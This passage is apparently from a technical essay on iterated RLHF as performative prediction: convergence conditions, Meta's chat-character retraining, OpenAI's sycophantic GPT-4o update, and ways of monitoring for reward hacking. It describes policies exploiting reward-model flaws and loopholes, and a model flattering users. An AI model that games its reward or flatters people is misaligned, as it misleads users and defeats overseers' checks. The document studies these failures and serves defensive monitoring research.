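2. The policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person or another model picks the better one.
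3. The company fits a reward model to these judgments. The reward model gives any response a score r(x, y).
4. The company trains the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference policy.

The usual reward model assumes that people prefer response y₀ to y₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

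In a single pass through these stages, the policy's responses change in the last stage, but the reward model is not refitted to them, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Training can still go wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the policy's scores almost always keep rising, while its quality by human standards rises for a while and then often falls. This happens because the reward model is inaccurate on unfamiliar responses.

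The loop appears when the company collects judgments on the new policy's responses, refits the reward model and trains the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this as a case of performative prediction. Here θ is the reward model, and deploying it means training a policy against it and collecting judgments on that policy's responses. A data point is a prompt, two responses and a judgment, and D(θ) is the distribution of these data points.

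The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual judgment. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so γ is zero, and the original theorem can apply only if the company also penalizes large parameters.

Training on users' reactions creates a similar loop. Ratings, or whether people continue a conversation, replace paid judgments, and the model's users supply the data. Some methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, so θ is the policy itself.

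### Responses, judgments and prompts

When the company moves from θ to θ′, the comparisons can change in three ways:

- **Responses:** the new policy answers the same prompts differently.
- **Judgments:** people judge the same two responses differently, for example because they have grown tired of a style that the model uses often.
- **Prompts:** people ask for different things, or different people use the model.

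This split is original analysis and does not come from the studies below. It amounts to writing the probability of a comparison under θ as

Q(x) · π(y₀ | x) · π(y₁ | x) · J(judgment | x, y₀, y₁),

where the distribution of prompts Q, the policy π and the judgments J can all depend on θ. Replacing these one at a time leads from D(θ) to D(θ′) in three steps. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most the sum of the three steps, although the size of each step can depend on the order.

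The company can measure the change in responses without releasing anything. It saves both policies, gives them the same stored prompts, and has the same annotators judge both sets of responses in the same week and in random order, so a recession or a competitor can't explain the difference. The company can also do this for reward models it never intends to use, though each one requires a training run.

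A released model causes changes in people's judgments and prompts. Asking annotators every month to judge the same old comparisons would show whether their judgments drift, but new guidelines or changing fashions could also cause the drift. To isolate the model's effect, the company could randomly assign users to different policies for several weeks, then compare how they judge identical responses and what they ask. Users share prompts and opinions with each other, so the trial could suffer from interference between groups.

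In a long conversation, the change in prompts is harder to separate from the change in responses, because each prompt includes the model's own earlier responses. Some of the change in prompts is therefore a change in those responses.

### An example with two responses

Suppose the company trains the policy to maximize the average score minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy π_ref. The best policy is then proportional to

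π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this as tilting the original policy towards better responses. The temperature τ sets how strong the tilt is.

If there are only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy chooses them equally often, the trained policy chooses A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)),

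where Δ is A's score minus B's. The slope of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p)/τ. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the slope is at most 1/(4τ).

| Lead of A over B (Δ) | Chance of A at τ = 1 | Chance of A at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| Steepest slope | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A comparison contains two sampled responses. If exchanging A for B counts as a distance of 1, the distribution of response pairs moves by at most 1/(2τ) per unit of Δ. To express the sensitivity in terms of θ, the company must also know how much Δ changes per unit of the reward model's parameters.

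As τ approaches zero, the policy jumps from B to A as soon as A's score is higher. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies such jumps for general rewards, where a tiny change in the reward can change the optimal policy abruptly if several actions tie for best. It proves that entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for being random, restores a finite limit on the policy's response to a change in reward, though it also makes the policy more random.

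For a similar reason, Wolf and colleagues argued that D(θ) generally has no finite sensitivity, since small changes in the reward model can greatly change the trained policy. In the two-response example, their penalty of τ = 0.0001 gives a finite but large limit of 2,500. A lead of 0.001 would make the optimal policy choose A more than 99.99% of the time. Training often stops before the policy reaches this optimum, so the actual response also depends on the training algorithm and how long it runs.

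A strong response by the policy does not by itself make retraining unstable. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, however often the policy writes A. Every refit then gives Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the contraction factor is zero at any temperature.

The policy does change the number of useful comparisons. At τ = 0.1, it now chooses A 98% of the time, and only about 3% of pairs contain both responses. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of Δ is about 0.35, and roughly one refit in eight would wrongly rank B above A. In those cases, sampling error would make the policy switch almost entirely to B. This calculation also assumes that the reward model can represent people's judgments exactly. A reward model too simple to fit them everywhere gives different scores when the mix of responses changes, so its contraction factor need not be zero.

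If judgments respond too, the policy can amplify the response. Suppose people tire of A when they see it often, so that refitting gives

Δₖ₊₁ = 0.3 − 0.6pₖ.

This effect is weak, lowering the share of people who prefer A from 57% when they never see it to 43% when they always see it. The contraction factor is at most 0.6/(4τ), a bound of 0.15 at temperature τ = 1 and 1.5 at τ = 0.1. Retraining settles on a policy that writes A half the time at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 it ends up alternating between policies that write A 93% and 7% of the time.

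If people instead grow fond of what they see, so that Δₖ₊₁ = −0.3 + 0.6pₖ, the low-temperature policy settles at either 93% or 7%, depending on where it started. A company that measured only how people respond to the policy and found a small effect could therefore miss the instability.

### Performative reinforcement learning

In a conversation, the model's response also influences what the user writes next. Reinforcement learning models this as a Markov decision process, in which the policy chooses an action in each state, receives a reward, and moves to another state with some transition probability. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. For a chatbot, the rewards change when people's judgments change, and the transition probabilities change when what users write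 next changes.

They represent a policy by its occupancy d, where d(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Rewards and transitions have separate sensitivities:

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖.

In each round, the learner finds the best occupancy for the current environment, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖². Mandal and colleagues proved that this converges to a stable point if

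λ > 12 h⁴ S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p).

Here S is the number of states and h is 1/(1 − discount factor), roughly the number of steps that matter. The penalty provides the curvature that γ does in the original theorem. With ten states, ε_p counts 25 times as much as an equal ε_r.

The condition holds for any finite sensitivities if λ is large enough, but a heavily penalized policy may earn little reward. The condition is also very strict. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1, it requires ε_r to be below about 0.00000013, even if transitions do not respond to the policy.

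Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid where one agent steers towards a goal and other agents can overrule its moves. The other agents followed a softmax rule, with a parameter equal to 1/τ in the example above. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when this parameter was 200, which allows a slope of up to 50, but converged when the responses were smoother. With the parameter at 10, it converged only when λ was large enough. These results agree with the theorem, but the experiment varied the smoothness of a known response rule and did not test whether ε_r and ε_p can be estimated from data.

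A chatbot has too many possible conversations for a condition that grows with the number of states to be practical. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replaced this number with the number of features that describe each state and action. Their theorem requires the sensitivity of the transitions to be below a fixed limit, so a larger penalty can no longer compensate for every response. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that also depend on their own previous state, and its requirement for λ is similar to the original one.

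Retraining can also converge to a policy that is worse than others available. In a five-state simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining never left its starting policy, which was stable and chose all actions equally often. Another algorithm found a better policy.

Mandal (2026) warned in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that the sensitivity assumptions are hard to verify and can fail when other agents adapt to the policy. Farina and Perdomo had avoided such assumptions in prediction by choosing at random among several models. Mandal proved that the same solution does not always work in reinforcement learning. In his counterexample, a policy must survive several steps in a row, and the environment always raises the danger of whichever action the policy relies on. For every random mixture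 of policies, some other policy would do better in the environments that the mixture creates.

A weaker kind of stability, which compares actions in each state only in proportion to how often the deployed policies visit that state, is always achievable. For the stronger kind, Mandal's algorithm leaves an error that grows with how much transition probabilities can change. The two kinds coincide when the counterexample has only one step, so the difficulty comes from long interactions rather than single responses.

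### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues repeated the RLHF loop four times with small models. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions. A much larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, compared the answers in place of human judges, and a reward model with 70 million parameters learned from those comparisons. The gold model never changed and the instructions always came from the same collection, so the experiment covers changes in responses but not in judgments or instructions.

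In the first round, policies that moved far from the reference policy had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the reference policy each round kept positive gold scores even when they moved equally far. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed, but improved little after the third round. Results were best when the reward model learned from data from all rounds. When each policy continued from the previous one, training often failed to undo earlier overoptimization.

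The narrowing gap is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about the contraction factor. Wolf and colleagues compared the scores of the small and gold reward models but did not measure the distance between successive datasets or between successive reward models, so their results do not give an estimate of ε.

Training on all past data also changes the retraining rule. In the bank's forecast example, where average losses are 1 + aθ, refitting to the pooled loans from all rounds converges even for a = −1.2, because each new round has less weight than the last. For a = 1.2 it still diverges, but slowly. So stability with pooled data doesn't show that refitting to only the latest data would be stable. In the experiment, training on only the latest data improved on a single round, but by less than pooling did.

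### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop with real users. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters and deployed the later ones on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team sampled conversations, had annotators compare responses, refitted the reward models and trained the next version.

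The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on comparisons from stored conversations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
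| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. This drop reflects changes in responses, prompts and the rest of the product, so it is not an estimate of the deployed model's effect.

The last row suggests that judgments changed less. One reward model could fit all four batches about equally well, which would be difficult if annotators had reversed their preferences. Nie and colleagues attributed this to nearly constant annotation guidelines. However, the batches contained different comparisons, so the table does not show whether people would still judge the same pair the same way. The annotators' judgments may also have been steadier than users' tastes.

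In a separate experiment, the team trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a randomized trial, the policy trained on newer prompts increased use among active users by 10.6% relative to the other. The difference between old and new prompts therefore mattered for training, but the trial can't separate the earlier models' influence on the prompts from other changes over time, because it randomized which policy people received, not which model had produced the prompts.

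The sequence of versions is also poor data for estimating a contraction factor, because the team kept changing the procedure. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model trained on user conversations, but in only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal conversations. Use among active users fell by 2.9%, and the model used far more emojis. The team then changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. Later versions recovered, but they might not have if the team had kept retraining by a fixed rule.

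### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

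OpenAI's account includes no measurement of any of the three changes. The trial recorded how people reacted to the new responses, but not whether their reactions would change after months of flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If users enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, the model has changed their judgments, and a short trial would miss this. In the later account, OpenAI also wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, but it did not estimate how much of this change in prompts its own models had caused.

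The episode involved one update, which OpenAI withdrew, so it is not evidence that retraining diverges. The same failure could happen in a stable loop. If users always give flattering responses the same high ratings, their judgments have zero sensitivity, and retraining can settle on a policy that flatters them. The convergence condition could then hold throughout, so an alarm based on it would not go off.

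## Whether the estimate could give warning during training

A company that repeats RLHF could estimate in every round how strongly its training data respond to the reward model, and check whether the convergence condition holds. A failed check might warn the company before the policy visibly gets worse. A search of research preprints found no published implementation of this, though companies may run something like it privately.

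The closest published idea is in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), where Gauthier, Bach and Jordan studied how a policy's responses change the next reward model and how that change affects the policy's future scores. Ordinary RLHF ignores this influence, so some of it remains even after training has settled. In an appendix, they suggested that a statistical test could track the remainder during deployment, but they did not build one. The remainder is also a different quantity from both ε and the contraction factor.

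An alarm is useful only if the company has the resources to take the measurement in every round, knows which value is dangerous, and can infer something about the next round from the current one. The company must also be able to repeat the test without many false alarms, and the threshold must be relevant to the quality of the policy.

### A protocol with two branches

The easiest quantity to test directly is the contraction factor. The following protocol does not come from a published study.

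1. Take the current reward model and make a second one that differs slightly from it.
2. Train one policy against each, from the same starting policy and with the same settings.
3. Give both policies the same prompts, and have the same annotators judge both sets of responses in random order.
4. Refit a reward model to each set of judgments.
5. Divide the distance between the two refitted reward models by the distance between the two original ones.

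The distance should be based on the models' scores rather than their parameters. The company can store a fixed set of response pairs, calculate the margin by which each reward model scores one response above the other, and take the root-mean-square difference between the two models' margins.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison in a proof. It follows two retraining sequences from different starting points and shows that the gap between them shrinks to zero if the feedback is weak enough.

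In the earlier example where people tire of response A, refitting gives A a score lead of 0.3 − 0.6p, where p is the share of responses that are A. At temperature τ = 0.1, suppose A has no lead in one branch and a lead of 0.1 in the other. The policies then choose A 50% and 73% of the time, the refitted leads are 0 and −0.139, and the measured factor is 1.39. If the starting leads are instead 0 and 0.5, the second policy chooses A 99% of the time, the refitted leads are 0 and −0.30, and the factor is only 0.59, so the larger starting difference hides the instability.

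Annotators who judge both policies in the same week would not have time to tire of A, so measuring this effect would again take a randomized trial with users.

### Can the company afford to measure it?

The estimate is very noisy. If each policy in the example supplies 1,000 comparisons, the factor of 1.39 has a standard error of about 1.35. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 180,000 comparisons per policy.

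Training also adds noise. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with two reward objectives and three random seeds for each. The effect it measured ranged from −0.070 to 0.110 under one objective and from 0.063 to 0.110 under the other, so the seed mattered more than the objective. Refitting the reward model can add noise too. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models performed about equally well on familiar data but scored unfamiliar responses differently, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. These differences tended to grow during RLHF.

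The protocol therefore needs a control: another policy trained against the unchanged reward model with a different seed. Suppose the original reward models are 0.10 apart, the refitted ones are 0.14 apart, and the refits from the control pair are 0.10 apart by chance. If the errors are independent, squared distances add, so the real difference after refitting is √(0.14² − 0.10²) = 0.098. This correction lowers the factor from 1.4 to 0.98, which no longer justifies a warning.

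With the control, the company trains three policies in each round instead of one. This takes little compute in a small simulation. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor for four complete rounds, so three policies would take about 26 hours per round. For a company's largest model, tripling the training compute would be hard to justify.

The best reply is to run the branches on a smaller model, or to calculate part of the response without a second branch. Gauthier and colleagues derived a formula for how the reward model responds to changes in the policy. For each of the policy's outputs, the formula multiplies the output's effect on the reward model's parameters by the effect of a small policy change on the output's probability, and it averages the results. It needs judgments on only one policy's outputs. But it treats prompts and judgments as fixed and leaves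 out how the policy responds to the reward model. It also requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model. In their practical version, the researchers replaced this matrix with the identity matrix.

Pooling estimates over many rounds would also reduce the noise. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) treats each real refit as an ideal refit plus a sampling error, discards the early models, and averages the later ones. This works for finding a stable point, but an alarm based on such an average would react late because old rounds would dilute any recent change.

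### Which value is dangerous?

The original condition, εβ/γ < 1, is hard to use because large neural reward models lack strong convexity, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledged. If the company trains only a final linear layer, a penalty on large weights makes γ positive, but such penalties are often small, so the condition would probably fail even when retraining is stable.

The measured contraction factor avoids this problem because it requires no value for β or γ, and the dangerous value is 1. One measurement still covers only one direction of change, so it could show a weak response in the scores for coding answers and miss a strong one in the scores for personal advice, just as the bank's mortgage updates did not reveal the response of business loans. Continuing both branches for several rounds would reveal the instability, because the difference between them increasingly points in the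 direction that grows fastest, but it would take several times the resources.

The choice of distance matters too. Wolf and colleagues rescaled every reward model's scores to mean zero and variance one before comparing them, because shifting all scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change which policy earns the higher average. But with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature, and a monitor that rescaled the scores would miss this change.

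Other developers can also make one company's measurement misleading. Mahrous and Di Pietro put the effects between learners in a matrix. Each entry is an upper bound on how far one learner's model can move another's best response. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, which is its long-run growth factor per round, is below 1. In one of their examples, each learner affects only the next one in a ring. Suppose four companies form such a ring and each effect has a strength of 1.2. If one company changes its model, the change passes through the other three and returns after four rounds, 2.07 times as large. A two-branch test over a single round would give a factor of zero, although retraining diverges.

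### Does this round predict the next?

A stronger policy may find an exploit that the current policies never try. The measurement would then be as uninformative as the bank's deployments below the cutoff for collateral. This objection is serious because exploits can spread quickly once a policy finds them.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated, without doing the task better. One language model judged the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The researchers could therefore compare the reward with and without the bonus at every step. A policy with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in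 six of eight runs. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and in five of the six runs the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

The policy's behaviour changed sharply during these runs without any refit, since the judges did not change. The same could happen within one round of iterated RLHF. The company would get its next contraction factor only after the policy had finished training and annotators had judged the results.

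*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers used a loophole. A policy that used loopholes more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times.

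Their simulator tracks the probability that the policy solves each task correctly, exploits a loophole or does something else. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other training set-ups. Its predictions of the median onset had an error of 11.3%. An estimate from five actual runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between runs.

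This is the best evidence that small runs can give warning about larger ones. However, the simulator learned from runs in which policies had already found the same loopholes, so its accuracy is little evidence that it could predict new exploits. Wang and colleagues reported another early clue. They measured how strongly each irrelevant feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. On the instruction-following task, the feature with the strongest association took over at step 116 and the one with the weakest at step 478. This clue has the same limitation, because a company can calculate the association only for a feature it already suspects.

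### Twenty rounds of tests

Suppose the true factor is exactly 1 and the company tests it in every round at the 5% level. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 rounds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A simple correction is to test each of 20 rounds at the 0.25% level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. With a standard error of 0.2, the estimate then has to exceed 1.56 to raise an alarm. If the true factor is 1.2, this happens in only 3.5% of rounds, so the company has about an even chance of seeing at least one alarm in 20 rounds. It also has to decide the number of rounds in advance.

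Sequential tests accumulate evidence from round to round and do not need a fixed end. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed such a test for repeated games, to detect when players stop behaving as an equilibrium predicts. Their RLHF paper proposes this framework for monitoring. It relies on e-values, non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. An e-value is like the payout on a bet of 1 that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and a gambler who reinvests all winnings has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 times the original stake.

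For the contraction factor, let z be the estimate minus 1, divided by its standard error. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true factor, exp(z − ½) is a valid e-value for the hypothesis that the factor is at most 1. The company multiplies the e-values from successive rounds and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the true factor is 1.2 and the standard error is 0.2, the alarm comes after about seven rounds on average.

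A long stable period slows this test. If the factor is 0.8 for ten rounds and then rises to 1.2, the product shrinks to about three ten-millionths before the rise, and the alarm comes about 37 rounds after it. The company can instead start a new product in every round and follow all of them. The games paper raises the threshold in proportion to the number of products, which gives a threshold of 400 for 20 products. With this method, the alarm comes about 13 rounds after the change.

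All these tests assume that training is safe until the data show otherwise. A cautious company could instead continue only when it has strong evidence that the factor is below 1. With a true factor of 0.8 and the same standard error, it would need about seven rounds to collect that evidence, and it would need another justification for running those rounds.

### Does crossing the threshold matter?

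Earlier examples showed that a contraction factor above 1 does not prove that retraining diverges. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved only that, above their threshold, there are specially constructed cases in which the learners' total excess loss grows in proportion to time for on the order of 1/(ρ − 1) rounds, where ρ is the spectral radius. For ρ = 1.05, that is on the order of 20 rounds. Many other systems above the threshold may behave well.

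A factor below 1 gives even less reassurance about quality. Gauthier and colleagues argued that iterated RLHF can settle on a bad policy, which they called alignment collapse, because the policy exploits errors in the reward model and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. In one simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where the true value was highest at one target point, and the reward model was a small neural network. The policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values.

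They also tried to prevent the collapse by correcting the policy's reward for its influence on the next reward model. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, when they calculated the correction from the simulated judge's true preferences, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons that were not ties. When they estimated the correction from successive reward models instead, the corrected policy won 55%. The improvement came from changing what the policy learned to optimize, and a test of whether retraining converges would not have shown that the change was needed.

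If small differences between branches keep growing over several rounds, the final policy depends on details the company did not choose deliberately, such as which comparisons it happened to collect. That is the best argument for the alarm and a good reason to examine the policies before continuing, even if retraining would eventually settle.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for signs that a system is about to change abruptly. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. Successive observations then become more alike, which raises their autocorrelation, and disturbances accumulate, which raises the variance. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) calls these two increases the classical indicators.

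The bank's forecast shows both effects. If each refit multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable point by a and adds a new sampling error, then a is also the correlation between successive forecasts.

| Factor a | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Variance, relative to one round's sampling error | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 0.95 |
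| −0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 | −0.95 |

A company could look for the same pattern in its sequence of reward models without training a second branch. It would have to watch for strongly negative autocorrelation as well as rising autocorrelation, because when people tire of what the policy writes often, retraining becomes unstable by alternating, as in the last row.

The estimate needs as much data as regressing each model on the one before, which gave an imprecise and biased estimate of the factor even after 20 retrainings. Detecting a change in the factor takes still more data. Wolf and colleagues ran only four rounds, and Meta's 15 versions did not follow a fixed procedure.

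Even with long records, these indicators have often failed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for honey bee colony collapse. Earlier studies it cites found that the indicators gave false alarms about abrupt sea ice loss and were of limited use on real lake data, although another found that a lake's flickering between two states gave warning before it changed.

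*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that the indicators can rise when no tipping point is near, and can stay flat if the observed quantity hardly reflects the part of the system that is losing stability. For example, the average reward over all prompts could stay steady while the scores for personal advice become unstable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* adds that, in systems with several dimensions, the indicators may appear only very close to the tipping point.

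Choosing the indicator after the fact is another danger. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers can pick observables, filters and thresholds that accurately signal past tipping points but fail on future ones. It also studies systems where one part drives another, and finds cases where only the upstream part gives warning. In RLHF, a company might see the reward model lose stability and still get no warning of what the policy will do.

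The theory of slowing down applies when a system loses stability gradually. A policy that suddenly finds a loophole may recover quickly from small disturbances until it finds the loophole.

### Simpler signals

Companies can track several other quantities without a second branch, such as how often the reward model agrees with people about fresh responses. At Meta, this agreement fell from 72% to 57% within a month. A sequential test can detect a drop of this size with few judgments. If the test compares an accuracy of 57% with one of 72%, each correct prediction multiplies the evidence for a drop by 0.79 and each wrong one by 1.54. The product reaches 20 after about 60 judgments, whereas the two-branch estimate needed 180,000 comparisons per policy.

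The drop is hard to interpret. Meta's newest reward model did much worse on the following batch in all three months for which the company reported results, so a warning based on the drop would have been triggered every month. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the most accurate reward model did not necessarily produce the best policy. A drop in accuracy is still a good signal that the reward model needs new data.

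The gap between the reward model's scores and trusted judgments is closer to what the company cares about. Wang and colleagues used this gap, together with the frequency of the irrelevant feature among high-scoring answers, to define when hacking began. The gap marks the onset in their experiment by definition, and they could measure it only because they had added the bias themselves. Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores as well as averages. As policies moved far from the starting policy, the two distributions diverged in ways the averages did not capture. Checking 2,000 prompts every 300 steps with their large judge model took about 18 hours, half as long as the training. Such frequent checks would be expensive with human judges.

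Measuring divergence from the starting policy takes almost no extra work, because the usual training penalty already requires it, but no fixed value marks the point of danger. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, quality collapsed beyond a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 200 in the first round but not in the fourth, so a limit chosen in the first round would have stopped later policies that were doing well.

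Other detectors look for signs of reward hacking directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one that flags responses whose internal representation in the reward model lies far from the usual range. Another changes the formatting and the meaning of a response separately and checks which change affects the score more. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automated detectors on 15,247 training episodes in settings such as video games and simulated robots. The detectors found 81.7% of the cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct, with less than 5% extra computation. These figures don't measure how far ahead the detectors could predict hacking.

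To measure timing, Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the prompts, responses and training steps, but not the separate bonus. The table compares the estimated onset with the reference step for their detection agent, which searches the log with analysis tools, and for a fixed monitor, which judges each step in isolation.

| Task and irrelevant feature | Reference step | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
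|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Health, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The agent's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, but the table shows only its accuracy in hindsight, because the agent compared early with late parts of the log. A detector running during training would have to recognize the change without the later entries. Even so, reading the log during a round could reveal an exploit while the policy is still training, before a two-branch test could produce any estimate.

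| Signal | Extra cost | Danger level | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction factor from two branches | At least two more policies per round, and very many judgments | 1 | Exploits that appear within a round, and stable but bad policies |
| Reward-model accuracy on fresh responses | From about 60 judgments for a large drop | None established | Mistakes that the annotators share |
| Gap between reward and trusted judgments | Repeated trusted judgments during training | None established | Flaws that the trusted judge shares |
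| Divergence from the starting policy | Almost none | Changes between rounds | Harmful changes close to the starting policy |
| Agent that reads the training log | Running another model | None needed | Exploits that look like better answers |
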